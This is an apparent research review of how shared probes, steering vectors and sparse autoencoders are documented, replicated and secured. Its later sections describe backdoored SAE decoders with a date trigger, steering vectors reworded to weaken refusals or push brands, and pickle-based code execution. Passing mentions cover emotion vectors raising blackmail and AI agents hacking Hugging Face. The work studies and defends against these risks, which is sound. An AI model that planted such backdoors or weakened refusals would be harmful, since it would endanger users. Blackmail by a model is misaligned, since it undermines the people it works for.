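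Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, by up to 76%, while reasoning ability was largely stable. Models consistently became more sycophantic when steered to answer harmful requests. Some side effects differed between models. Steering against one kind of false statement moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A publisher's list of side effects for one model may therefore not apply to another, even if the vector transfers.

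The useful effects also varied by task. The two best methods for making models answer harmful requests produced 4.5 to 9.4 units of the intended change for each unit of side effects. No method for reducing false statements produced more than 1.7, and some increased them.

Siu and colleagues found two ways to limit side effects. One was to reject directions that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. The other was conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target. It usually improved the balance between intended and unintended effects, but not for bias, probably because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones. It also failed badly in one test on Llama, where steering against false statements made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

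## Replications and the records they need

Replication can mean loading a published artifact and getting the published scores, repeating the training and getting an equivalent artifact, or repeating the study on another model and reaching the same conclusion. Success in one doesn't imply success in the others. A probe trained on mislabelled examples can give identical scores on every computer. A finding about Claude can also hold for Llama even though no vector made for Claude fits Llama.

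Reproducing the scores requires a record of every setting used to run the artifact. Repeating the training also requires the data and the training settings. Repeating the study on another model requires a description of the method that still makes sense if that model has a different number of layers.

### Getting the same scores from the same file

Tsatsos's appendix shows how many settings even a simple probe depends on. Standardisation is the easiest to illustrate. Before fitting a probe, he subtracts each coordinate's average over the training prompts, m, and divides by its standard deviation, s. The score is therefore

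score = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ + b

Suppose a probe standardizes two coordinates, then applies weights of 1 and 2 and an offset of zero. The coordinates have averages of 50 and 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. A harmful prompt with activation (40, 0.5) scores −1 + 2 = 1, and a harmless one with activation (60, −0.5) scores 1 − 2 = −1. A user who has the weights but not the scaling constants would get 41 for the harmful prompt and 59 for the harmless one. Both scores are far above zero, and the harmless prompt wrongly scores higher.

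Recomputing the constants on new prompts isn't a safe substitute, because a batch of mostly harmful prompts has a different average from the original ones. A publisher can instead build the constants into the probe, so that it gives the right scores on raw activations. The new weights are wᵢ/sᵢ and the new offset is b − Σ wᵢmᵢ/sᵢ, which gives (0.1, 4) and −5 in the example.

Other settings can also fail without an error message:

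| Setting | What Tsatsos did | What a wrong guess does |
|---|---|---|
| Layer number | counted from zero | reads the neighbouring layer |
| Last layer | used the software's output, which is normalised for this layer only | puts the activations on a different scale |
| Token rule | averaged the last eight tokens, with padding on the left | with padding on the right, averages in filler tokens |
| Prompt format | raw text, with no chat template | in Llama 3.1, a template can make five of the last eight tokens formatting |
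| Precision | 16-bit, but 4-bit for the 32-billion-parameter models | changes the activations slightly |
| Software version | did not fix it | may change any of the above |

The researcher checked the layer numbering in version 5.19.0 of the transformers library, but his notebook installed whatever version was current. After the experiments, the notebook service was supplying version 5.20.1. The difference probably didn't affect the results, but nobody can confirm which version produced them. He can't say which of three similar checkpoints he used in one preliminary run, either. Few papers document their settings this carefully, so other artifacts probably have similar gaps that nobody has listed.

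Scores may not match exactly even with every setting recorded. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) compared vectors made with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers on Gemma 2 27B and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Different hardware caused differences of a similar size, about 0.1%. Of the two common 16-bit formats, however, only bfloat16 worked, because float16 produced invalid values at the layer under study. A manifest should therefore name the format and include a few test prompts with their expected scores and an acceptable margin of error.

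### Retraining with a different seed

A difference of means involves no randomness, so the same texts, model and settings should give the same vector. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* recomputed Hollowell's vectors for Gemma 2 27B, and the new vectors passed all 24 checks, matching the originals to about one part in a billion. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so retraining on the same data gives nearly the same probe.

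SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed, and can end in many different solutions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and only 30% did for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

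The share of latents with a match rose slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in each SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So if one SAE has no deception latent, that is weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception.

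Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent recurred, on average, in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents recurred in nearly all of the others or nearly none. The average may be higher here because the researchers used smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 latents, and matched latents by a looser rule, using only their decoder directions.

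Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off the latents that rarely recurred barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they switched off four times as many of these as of the stable latents. Descriptions of the rarely recurring latents mentioned word fragments more often (39%, against 11% for stable latents). As a group, however, these latents covered much the same part of the activation space in each SAE. Similarly, in the earlier example, rotating two latents changed what each one meant but not what they encoded together.

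A publisher can train a few extra SAEs and report how often each latent recurs across them. Doing this for a whole suite would take a lot of compute, but it is reasonable for one layer, especially if a safety claim depends on one or two latents there.

The random seed also belongs in the record. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in the first Gemma Scope, which Paulo and Belrose learned only by asking the team. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers of that suite, and Paulo and Belrose think that group's positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

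### When the most important latents don't recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents at the very top of the importance ranking were less likely than random ones to recur in another SAE, the opposite of what we would expect if stable latents mattered more. They measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicted text when they set the latent to zero. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

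The cause is the extremely large activations that Kissane and colleagues left out of their transfer tests. They are so large that a single direction can account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer. An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Suppose the large activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and value 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and values of 6.25 each also reconstruct it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel.

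If an SAE may use 64 latents, both solutions are within the limit, so the random start determines which one it learns. Removing one latent of the pair leaves (5, −3.75), which adds an error in the second coordinate. The removed latent then seems very important, mostly because nothing cancels the other latent's second coordinate. A penalty on the size of the latents favours the single latent, since 10 is less than 12.5. With such a penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%.

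The large direction also inflates reconstruction scores. If it accounts for a share p of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − p)

In GPT-2, p, the share of total variance along a single direction, is 97%. The SAE's reported unexplained share is about 0.4% of the total, so it fails to explain about 13% of the variance outside that direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the corresponding direction.

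Delisle and Tan suggest subtracting this large direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Users of an existing SAE can get most of the benefit by excluding from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with the large direction is at least 0.01. Neither method makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Even with the large direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents recurred.

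Published suites have the same problem to different degrees. The unexplained share outside the large direction was typically 2.1 times the total figure for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen Team removed extreme activations during training but didn't state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. Each removed about 0.8% of activations and brought the ratio down to about 1.03. They had to run this experiment to find out that the exact cutoff made little difference.

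### SAEs with random parts

Other standard scores can also look good for an SAE that has learned little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with parts of them frozen at their random starting values or kept close to them. In the version that did best, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

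This version explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for a fully trained SAE. Machine-written descriptions of its latents scored 0.87, against 0.90, and its best single latent for a concept classified texts with 69% accuracy, against 72%. The two SAEs did equally well in a test of precise edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

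Korznikov and colleagues' claim that these baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the direction training moves it toward. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still change the decoder substantially. With the decoder completely frozen, the variance explained fell to 58% and the editing score to about 0.6.

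Single-latent classification is the exception. At one level of sparsity, the completely fixed decoder scored 70%, the same as the trained one. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance, so this test shows very little about whether training found meaningful directions.

One study tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43% of the directions. A publisher should therefore report a partly random SAE's scores alongside the real one's. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 chip.

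### Emotion vectors on other models

Anthropic's study of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best-documented attempts at replication on other models. Anthropic used 205,200 short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged Claude's activations on its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions and removed directions that also varied in neutral dialogues.

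The emotion vectors varied most along a direction that matched human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and second most along one that matched arousal (how energetic it is). Steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and made misbehaviour such as blackmail more common. Outsiders could only test these conclusions on other models, because they can't run Claude's weights and Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories.

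A partial replication on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct found mostly similar results. However, the emotion reading at the start of the assistant's turn was much more correlated with the user's emotion in Llama (0.63) than in Claude (0.11). A monitor that used this reading to detect a desperate assistant might therefore work on Claude but react to the user's desperation instead on Llama.

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) confirmed several of the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including that the vectors detect implied emotions and are related to the model's preferences. Hollowell generated new stories with Claude and tested the base version of Gemma 2 27B. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models.

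| Model | Correlation with human valence ratings | With arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's study | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The correlations in the last two rows are slightly inflated because each is the highest found at any layer. These rows also use a different set of human ratings. Valence is still a fairly robust result, since it appeared in all three open models, although at different depths. In Gemma-4-E4B it was strongest at layer 16 or earlier and, with one set of stories, almost disappeared by layer 18.

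Arousal is less robust. The smaller models' results depended on which of them had written the stories. With stories by Apertus, the correlations were at most 0.21. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, close to the original result, when he analysed all 171 emotions. When he analysed only the 45 with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second direction, so he doesn't count the 0.67 as a replication. Anthropic's description didn't specify which set of emotions to use, and that choice alone could decide whether a headline result seemed to replicate.

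Hollowell deals with such gaps by labelling where each setting came from. He copied some settings exactly, such as averaging from the 50th token onwards. He had only a general rule for others, such as a layer "about two-thirds" of the way through, which he set to layer 31 of 46. He chose the rest himself. He cites work by Jeong in which differences in implementation reduced the agreement between studies almost to zero. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which mainly compares twelve models, also tests one such difference. For two of the models, it kept eight of Jeong's settings and changed only the numerical precision, from 8-bit to 16-bit.

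Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested steering. Their results support Anthropic's account of how models represent emotions, but not the more safety-relevant finding that the vectors can cause misbehaviour.

A failed replication on another model is also hard to interpret. Lindsey reported that Claude can sometimes notice when researchers add a concept's vector to its activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* found no such case in 400 trials across several layers and strengths. Lindsey's result could still be correct for Claude, which differs from Llama in training and perhaps in size.

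### An example manifest

The manifest below describes Tsatsos's probe for Llama-3.1-8B. "To add" marks information missing from his paper that a publisher would have to supply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | logistic regression probe for prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse; higher scores mean less safe |
| Contents | 4,096 weights, one offset, 4,096 averages and 4,096 standard deviations |
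| Model | meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B; exact revision to add |
| Tokenizer | the model's own, at the same revision; no start token; padding on the left |
| Precision | bfloat16, not compressed |
| Layer | residual stream after the 18th layer, before normalisation; layer 17 counting from zero |
| Token rule | average of the last eight prompt tokens; raw text, no chat template |
| Scaling | subtract the stored averages, then divide by the stored standard deviations; do not recompute either |
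| Training data | XSTest, 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, CC-BY-4.0; dataset revision to add |
| Probe licence | to add |
| Seed | none needed for fitting; 0 for sampling the ordinary instructions used in testing |
| Software | transformers version not recorded; scikit-learn and PyTorch versions to add |
| AUROC | 0.889 on held-out XSTest groups; 0.669 on OR-Bench |
| Text-only baseline | 0.728 on XSTest; 0.640 on OR-Bench |
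| Threshold | 0; flags 59% of toxic prompts, 35% of harmless prompts that sound harmful and 1% of ordinary instructions |
| Tested successors | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: 0.870 on XSTest, 0.711 on OR-Bench; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 0.900 and 0.693 |
| Known failures | a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts catches 22% of toxic OR-Bench prompts; not tested with chat formatting |
| Test prompts | three prompts with expected scores and a margin of error, to add |
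| Checksum | SHA-256 of the probe file, to add |

The XSTest figure is 0.889 rather than the 0.908 in the paper's main results because the main results can use a different layer in each round of testing. The published file would contain a probe for one fixed layer, so its manifest should give the score for that layer. "Not recorded" is also a useful entry, since it shows users where to look if their scores don't match.

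The record for a steering vector also needs to include the units of α, the behaviour that a positive α increases, the token positions, known side effects and a comparison with prompting. The record for an SAE needs its training seed, any cutoff for extreme activations and its scores alongside those of a partly random SAE.

### Checksums and signatures

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit checksum, which people usually write as 64 characters. It splits the file into blocks of 64 bytes, starts from a fixed number and mixes each block into that number in 64 rounds of simple operations. A tiny change in the file gives a very different checksum. For example, the checksum of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same checksum.

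A matching checksum shows that two files are identical, but not who made them, whether they work or whether they are safe. An attacker who can edit the download page can replace both the file and its checksum, so a checksum printed in the paper is safer. A mismatch doesn't always mean tampering, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the checksum.

Checksums can detect changes in datasets too. Hollowell published one for his test collection of 47,274 documents, but he hadn't pinned the versions of the public datasets it came from. If one of those datasets changes, the checksum will show that a rebuilt collection is different, but it can't restore the original.

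A digital signature adds evidence about who published a file. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's checksum to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key can create a valid signature. A match shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. Users still have to know whose key it is and whether that person described the file correctly.

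The Python Package Index page for *lmprobe*, a free library for training probes, lists a SHA-256 checksum for each file. It also shows a signed record linking the file to its publisher through GitHub's automated build service. The index verified this record on 22 April 2026, but warns that it can't guarantee the quality or security of any package. The signature covers the library but not the probes that people train and save with it.

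### What existing formats cover

| Practice | What it records | What a user may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens settings file | model name, place in the model, dimensions, input scaling, often the training dataset | exact model revision, test results, successors that the SAE works on |
| Hugging Face model card | free text, plus fields such as licence, base model and datasets | standard fields for layer, token rule and scaling |
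| Hugging Face revision | an identifier for each version of an upload | which version of the language model the author used |
| OpenSSF model signing | a signed list of checksums for the files in a release | whether the files are correct or useful |
| AI bill of materials | components, suppliers, datasets and licences, with optional fields for metrics and limitations | an agreed way to describe where and how to read activations |

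The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) designed its signing method for whole models, but the method works equally well for a folder containing one probe. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a product contains. Both have sections for AI models, and SPDX also has a field for decision thresholds.

Very little of this documentation is compulsory for someone publishing a probe. Loading software needs certain settings to open the file. Licences also impose conditions. CC-BY-4.0, for example, requires anyone who publishes an adapted Gemma Scope 2 SAE to credit the original and say that they changed it. EU law requires companies to document general-purpose AI models that they put on the market, but it has no specific rules for a researcher's steering vector. Model cards, signatures and bills of materials are generally voluntary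 for this kind of release.

No common standard covers the details most likely to break reuse, such as whether layer numbers start at zero, which tokens to average, which scaling constants to apply and what α = 1 means. Publishers can put these details in a model card or a bill of materials, but two publishers may describe the same layer differently, and software can't reliably compare the descriptions. No standard requires a list of successor models on which the artifact still works, either.

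Training libraries could fill much of this gap. *lmprobe* already takes the model name, layer, token rule, scaling method and seed as settings, and it can run text-only and random-direction baselines, so it could write most of the example manifest automatically. This would help when users rely on the defaults, which select the middle third of the model's layers and set no seed. The library also lets researchers publish recorded activations with their labels, so others can retrain a probe without running the language model.

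## Attack demonstrations: tampered files

Attackers have hidden ordinary malware in model files for years. In 2026, researchers showed that the numbers in an artifact can also do harm. They built SAEs and steering vectors that pass the usual quality checks but make a model do things its user never asked for.

### A backdoor in an SAE's decoder

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a modified copy of an existing SAE. The victim downloads it, may check its scores, and inserts it into a language model. The victim controls the model, the prompts and the software, and the attacker has no access after publication, so any change in behaviour has to come from the SAE.

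The hidden behaviour, or backdoor, was a harmless stand-in for malicious code. When asked to write a program, the model added a line that prints "Hello World". Ahlers and colleagues changed the SAE's decoder (the matrix D and the offset d) but not its encoder or the language model.

The experiment tested a tampered SAE at every layer of three chat models, using 139 programming tasks that don't mention the extra line. The models never wrote the line when run without an SAE or with the original one.

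| Model | Source of the SAEs | Layers | Tasks with the extra line: lowest layer, median, highest | Line ran when the code was tested, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 | 34 | 84.2%, 92.4%, 98.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen-Scope | 28 | 66.9%, 87.8%, 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 32 | 50.4%, 88.1%, 97.8% | 70.1% |

The attack worked best in the first third of the layers in Gemma and Llama, and in the middle third in Qwen. The rate could differ a lot between neighbouring layers. In Qwen, it was 66.9% at layer 4 and 91.4% at layer 5.

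A conditional version was supposed to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. At layer 6 of Gemma, it behaved correctly for both years on 98.6% of tasks, but the median across layers was only 9.0% for Gemma, 10.1% for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama, whose SAEs often added the line for 2023 too. A reliable trigger is therefore possible, but an attacker can't expect one at any given layer.

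Ahlers and colleagues trained one SAE per layer for each version of the attack and did not look for the strongest attack, so a determined attacker might do better. They also tested only one payload, and a complicated one might be harder to install.

### Normal latents, different output

The encoder alone computes the latents, so changing only the decoder doesn't change any latent's value on a given text. This holds even when the SAE is inserted into the model, because its output goes only to later layers.

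Suppose a model's activation is (3, 0, 0), and the SAE represents it with one latent that has the value 3 and the direction (1, 0, 0). An attacker changes the direction to (1, 0, 0.1). The latent is still 3, but the reconstruction is now (3, 0, 0.3). The squared error is 0.09, only 1% of the activation's squared length. If a later layer makes the model write the extra line whenever the third number exceeds 0.2, the model will now write it.

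The standard scores were not much better at revealing the attack. Ahlers and colleagues compared nine tampered SAEs, three per model, with the originals. The tampered SAEs added the line on 86% to 99% of tasks.

| Model | Change in loss recovered (percentage points) | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 to +0.35 | 0 to +0.5% |
| Qwen | −1.1 to −16.3 | +0.6% to +4.2% |
| Llama | −0.2 to −0.5 | 0 to +2.8% |

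A user who knew the original scores would probably notice the worst Qwen case, where loss recovered fell from 76.8% to 60.5%. Nobody would suspect the Gemma SAEs from their scores, two of which were slightly better than before. The two tests that switch latents off were good at revealing damage from pruning, but here their scores changed by at most 0.011 and 0.006 with 20 latents off.

The model could even score higher on coding tests with the tampered file than with the original. For Llama, the median share of tasks solved was 20.1% with the original SAEs and 33.8% with the tampered ones, compared with 67.6% for the model alone. The median change was a loss of 1.4 points for Gemma and 0.4 points for Qwen.

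### Reading beside the model or inserting the SAE

Many uses of an SAE don't expose the model's output to this attack. A researcher can copy an activation, run the encoder on the copy and see which latents are active, while the model continues with the original. A tampered encoder or a false description could still mislead the researcher.

The danger arises when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats a model with this replacement as a separate "proxy" with its own predictions, and testing the original model does not test this proxy.

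Users who want to edit latents can reduce the risk by keeping the error term, which *What is the functional role of SAE errors* defines as the mismatch between the original activation and its reconstruction. If a user changes the latents from f to f′ and then adds x − x̂ back, the model receives

x + D(f′ − f)

If the user edits nothing, this is exactly x, whatever the decoder contains. If the user edits one latent, only that latent's direction affects the result. In the toy example, raising the latent from 3 to 5 would still add 0.2 to the third number, so some risk remains. Ahlers and colleagues tested only full replacement.

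### Steering vectors with a hidden effect

A steering vector always changes the model's computation, so it has no safer, read-only use. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious author can slightly reword the example texts used to compute a vector so that it also weakens the model's refusals. They tested vectors for harmless goals, such as replying in Spanish or in lowercase, on a Gemma model and a Llama model.

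With the tampered vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors. On ordinary prompts, the advertised effect changed by at most 11 points, and the largest changes were improvements. When asked to look for harmful or tampered examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 17 of 960 altered texts.

Recomputing the vector from the published texts doesn't help, because the user gets the same harmful vector. Ahlers and colleagues suggest reproducible training as one protection for SAEs. It would reveal a swapped file but not bad training data.

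Aidakhmetov and colleagues' best defence was to remove the part of the vector that lies along the direction for refusal. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v·r)r

On average this closed 82% of the gap between the tampered and clean vectors, and it barely affected the advertised behaviour. But it works only against attacks on refusal. To stop a vector that promoted a product, for example, a user would need to know which other directions to remove.

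*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering package that promotes products. With the package, five models mentioned a chosen brand in 62% to 100% of replies to neutral shopping questions, compared with 4% to 60% without it, and they still refused at least 96% of harmful requests. The package contains two vectors and a component that decides which one to add for each input. A file holding a single vector couldn't carry this attack, which is one reason to prefer simple formats.

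### Files that run code when opened

Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function. An attacker can therefore write a pickle file that steals passwords or deletes data as soon as a user opens it to load the weights. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) quotes the warning in Python's documentation: "Only unpickle data you trust."

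Small artifacts carry this risk too. PyTorch's file format contains pickle files, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Scikit-learn, a common library for fitting probes, uses pickle or a related format, joblib. Yan and colleagues audited eight steering tools and found that four could run code from a file while loading it and that none checked signatures or checksums.

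Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to remove this risk. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a file has a short text header followed by raw numbers, with nothing to execute. Trail of Bits (2023) spent a week auditing the library, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the results supported wider use. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs are arrays of numbers, so publishers rarely have a good reason to use pickle. Users who have to open a pickle file can use Fickling, which blocks any function not on an approved list (Trail of Bits, *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025).

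The safetensors format doesn't make the numbers in a file trustworthy. A valid safetensors file could hold either the tampered decoder or the reworded-text vector. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes the same point about whole models, saying that safe formats and file scanners address what happens when a model is loaded, not how it behaves later.

The format also doesn't protect users from other files in the same download. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face whose settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that if the user had allowed custom code, the attacker's code would run before the software read any weights.

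The software that loads a file can also be malicious. PyPI (2026), the main public index of Python packages, reported that attackers had added password-stealing malware to the existing packages LiteLLM and telnyx.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an attack through a shared SAE, probe or steering vector. Known attacks on model files are mostly conventional. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the roughly 100 harmful models JFrog reported on Hugging Face contained ordinary malicious code, not learned backdoors.

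In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in the GGUF format, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had a Windows program hidden after the last weights, in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read. Some steering tools also use GGUF. The safetensors loader would reject a file with extra data at the end.

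The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a victim might never notice a tampered SAE. But attackers currently have little reason to try. Malware gets them passwords immediately, while a tampered SAE affects only people who insert it into a model, most of whom are running experiments. The risk would grow if companies put downloaded SAEs or vectors into products that write code or take actions. People already share vectors for popular models, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues point to a commercial steering service that Goodfire built on SAEs.

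### Which defence catches which fault

| Defence | Corruption in transit | Replaced file | Impersonated author | Malicious author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum on the download page | caught | missed if the attacker can edit the page | missed | missed |
| Checksum in the author's paper | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Signature | caught | caught, unless the attacker has the key | caught if the user knows the real author's key | missed |
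| Safetensors | changed numbers missed | code blocked, harmful numbers missed | code blocked, harmful numbers missed | code blocked, harmful numbers missed |
| Recomputing a vector from the published texts | caught | caught | missed if the impostor also supplied the texts | missed if the texts are harmful |
| Comparing behaviour with and without the artifact | large damage caught | sometimes caught | sometimes caught | sometimes caught |

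Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier that year. A break-in doesn't mean that anyone altered files, but it makes the checksum in the paper better to use than one on the hosting site.

An impostor can upload a fake copy of a model without breaking into anything. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Hugging Face hosted many fakes of well-known models, including a popular one that contained no neural network. Users therefore have to get the real author's key or account name from the paper or another independent source.

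Against a malicious author, only tests of what the artifact does can help.

### Testing behaviour with and without the artifact

Ahlers and colleagues recommend comparing the model's behaviour with the downloaded SAE to its behaviour alone and with a trusted SAE. They didn't test this defence, but their results and those on steering vectors suggest how to do it:

1. Run the same prompts with no artifact, with the downloaded one and with a trusted one, keeping all other settings the same and turning off random sampling.
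2. Look for content that appears only with the downloaded artifact, such as an extra line of code, a brand name or a web address.
3. Repeat the prompts with details that shouldn't matter, such as dates, names and formatting, changed.
4. Include harmful requests, even if the artifact has nothing to do with safety.

Comparing against a trusted artifact matters because untampered SAEs also change the model's behaviour. The original Llama SAEs lowered coding performance so much that they would also have looked suspicious in a comparison with the model alone. For a steering vector, users can make a trusted version from examples they wrote themselves.

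If a hidden behaviour appears on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears 5% of the time, 60 prompts leave about a 5% chance of missing it. This calculation doesn't help when the behaviour depends on a trigger that the test prompts lack. With the conditional SAE at layer 6 of Gemma, the output would look normal on every test prompt dated 2023, but the extra line would almost certainly appear on any prompt dated 2024. A tester who used only 2023 dates would miss it, however many prompts they ran.

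Screening the weights directly would avoid having to guess the trigger, but Ahlers and colleagues say that developing such methods for SAEs is still an open problem. For whole language models, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report detectors in *Lazare, veni foras* that flagged 91.4% of the models they had backdoored and 9.7% of clean ones. Tampered files are probably rare, so most flags would be false alarms, and every flagged file would still need a behavioural test.

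## Observed misuse and decisions about what to publish

A file that works as described can still do harm if someone uses it to make a model help with fraud or violence. In 2024, published research identified directions linked to refusal, and other people used the finding to remove safeguards from open models. These modified models are now easy to find, but it is hard to tell how much harm they have done or whether keeping any particular vector private would have prevented it.

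### Counts of modified models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for text-generating models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" or "roleplay". By 9 September 2025, 1,303 accounts had published 8,608 matching repositories, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads, not many more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single popular model with its safeguards intact.

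The top five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%. (The abstract gives the 60.6% figure for the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, but the detailed results refer to five.) Several of the largest accounts seem to specialise in converting models to other file formats, so the 8,608 repositories probably contain fewer than 8,608 separate modifications.

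The study then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. Most were plain requests with no attempt to trick the model. The modified models complied, partly or fully, with 80.0% of them on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the replies. In a sample of 300, it agreed with a human 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. For harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing message, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Only about 3% of the modified models' replies were nonsense or errors.

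These figures compare the averages of two groups, not each modified model with its own original. One of the five, a distilled DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. The selection also favoured large, recent models in each family, so a typical repository might behave differently. These details can't fully explain a gap this large. But compliance measures only whether a model answered, not whether its answer was correct or more informative than a web search.

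NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that at the end of May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models modified with one now-common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. This total is lower than the previous year's 8,608 because the earlier search covered every technique and also included role-playing models.

### What the counts leave out

These models run on the user's own computer and don't need the internet, so their developers never see the prompts and most use goes unobserved. NPR therefore had to rely on anecdotes. Several people on X said they had used modified models to generate pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a modification tool to a person who wanted to make scam calls. These cases show that some people want to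 misuse the models, but not that any attack or fraud succeeded because of one.

Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users. The same person may download a model again for each new computer or rented server, and someone who copies it from a friend isn't counted. Some users have good reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. The people NPR interviewed mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

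The counts are even weaker evidence about the effect of sharing steering vectors. They cover whole models with the changes already saved in the weights, so a person who downloads one never handles a vector. The model's maker may have used a published vector, computed a new one, or chosen a method that needs no vector.

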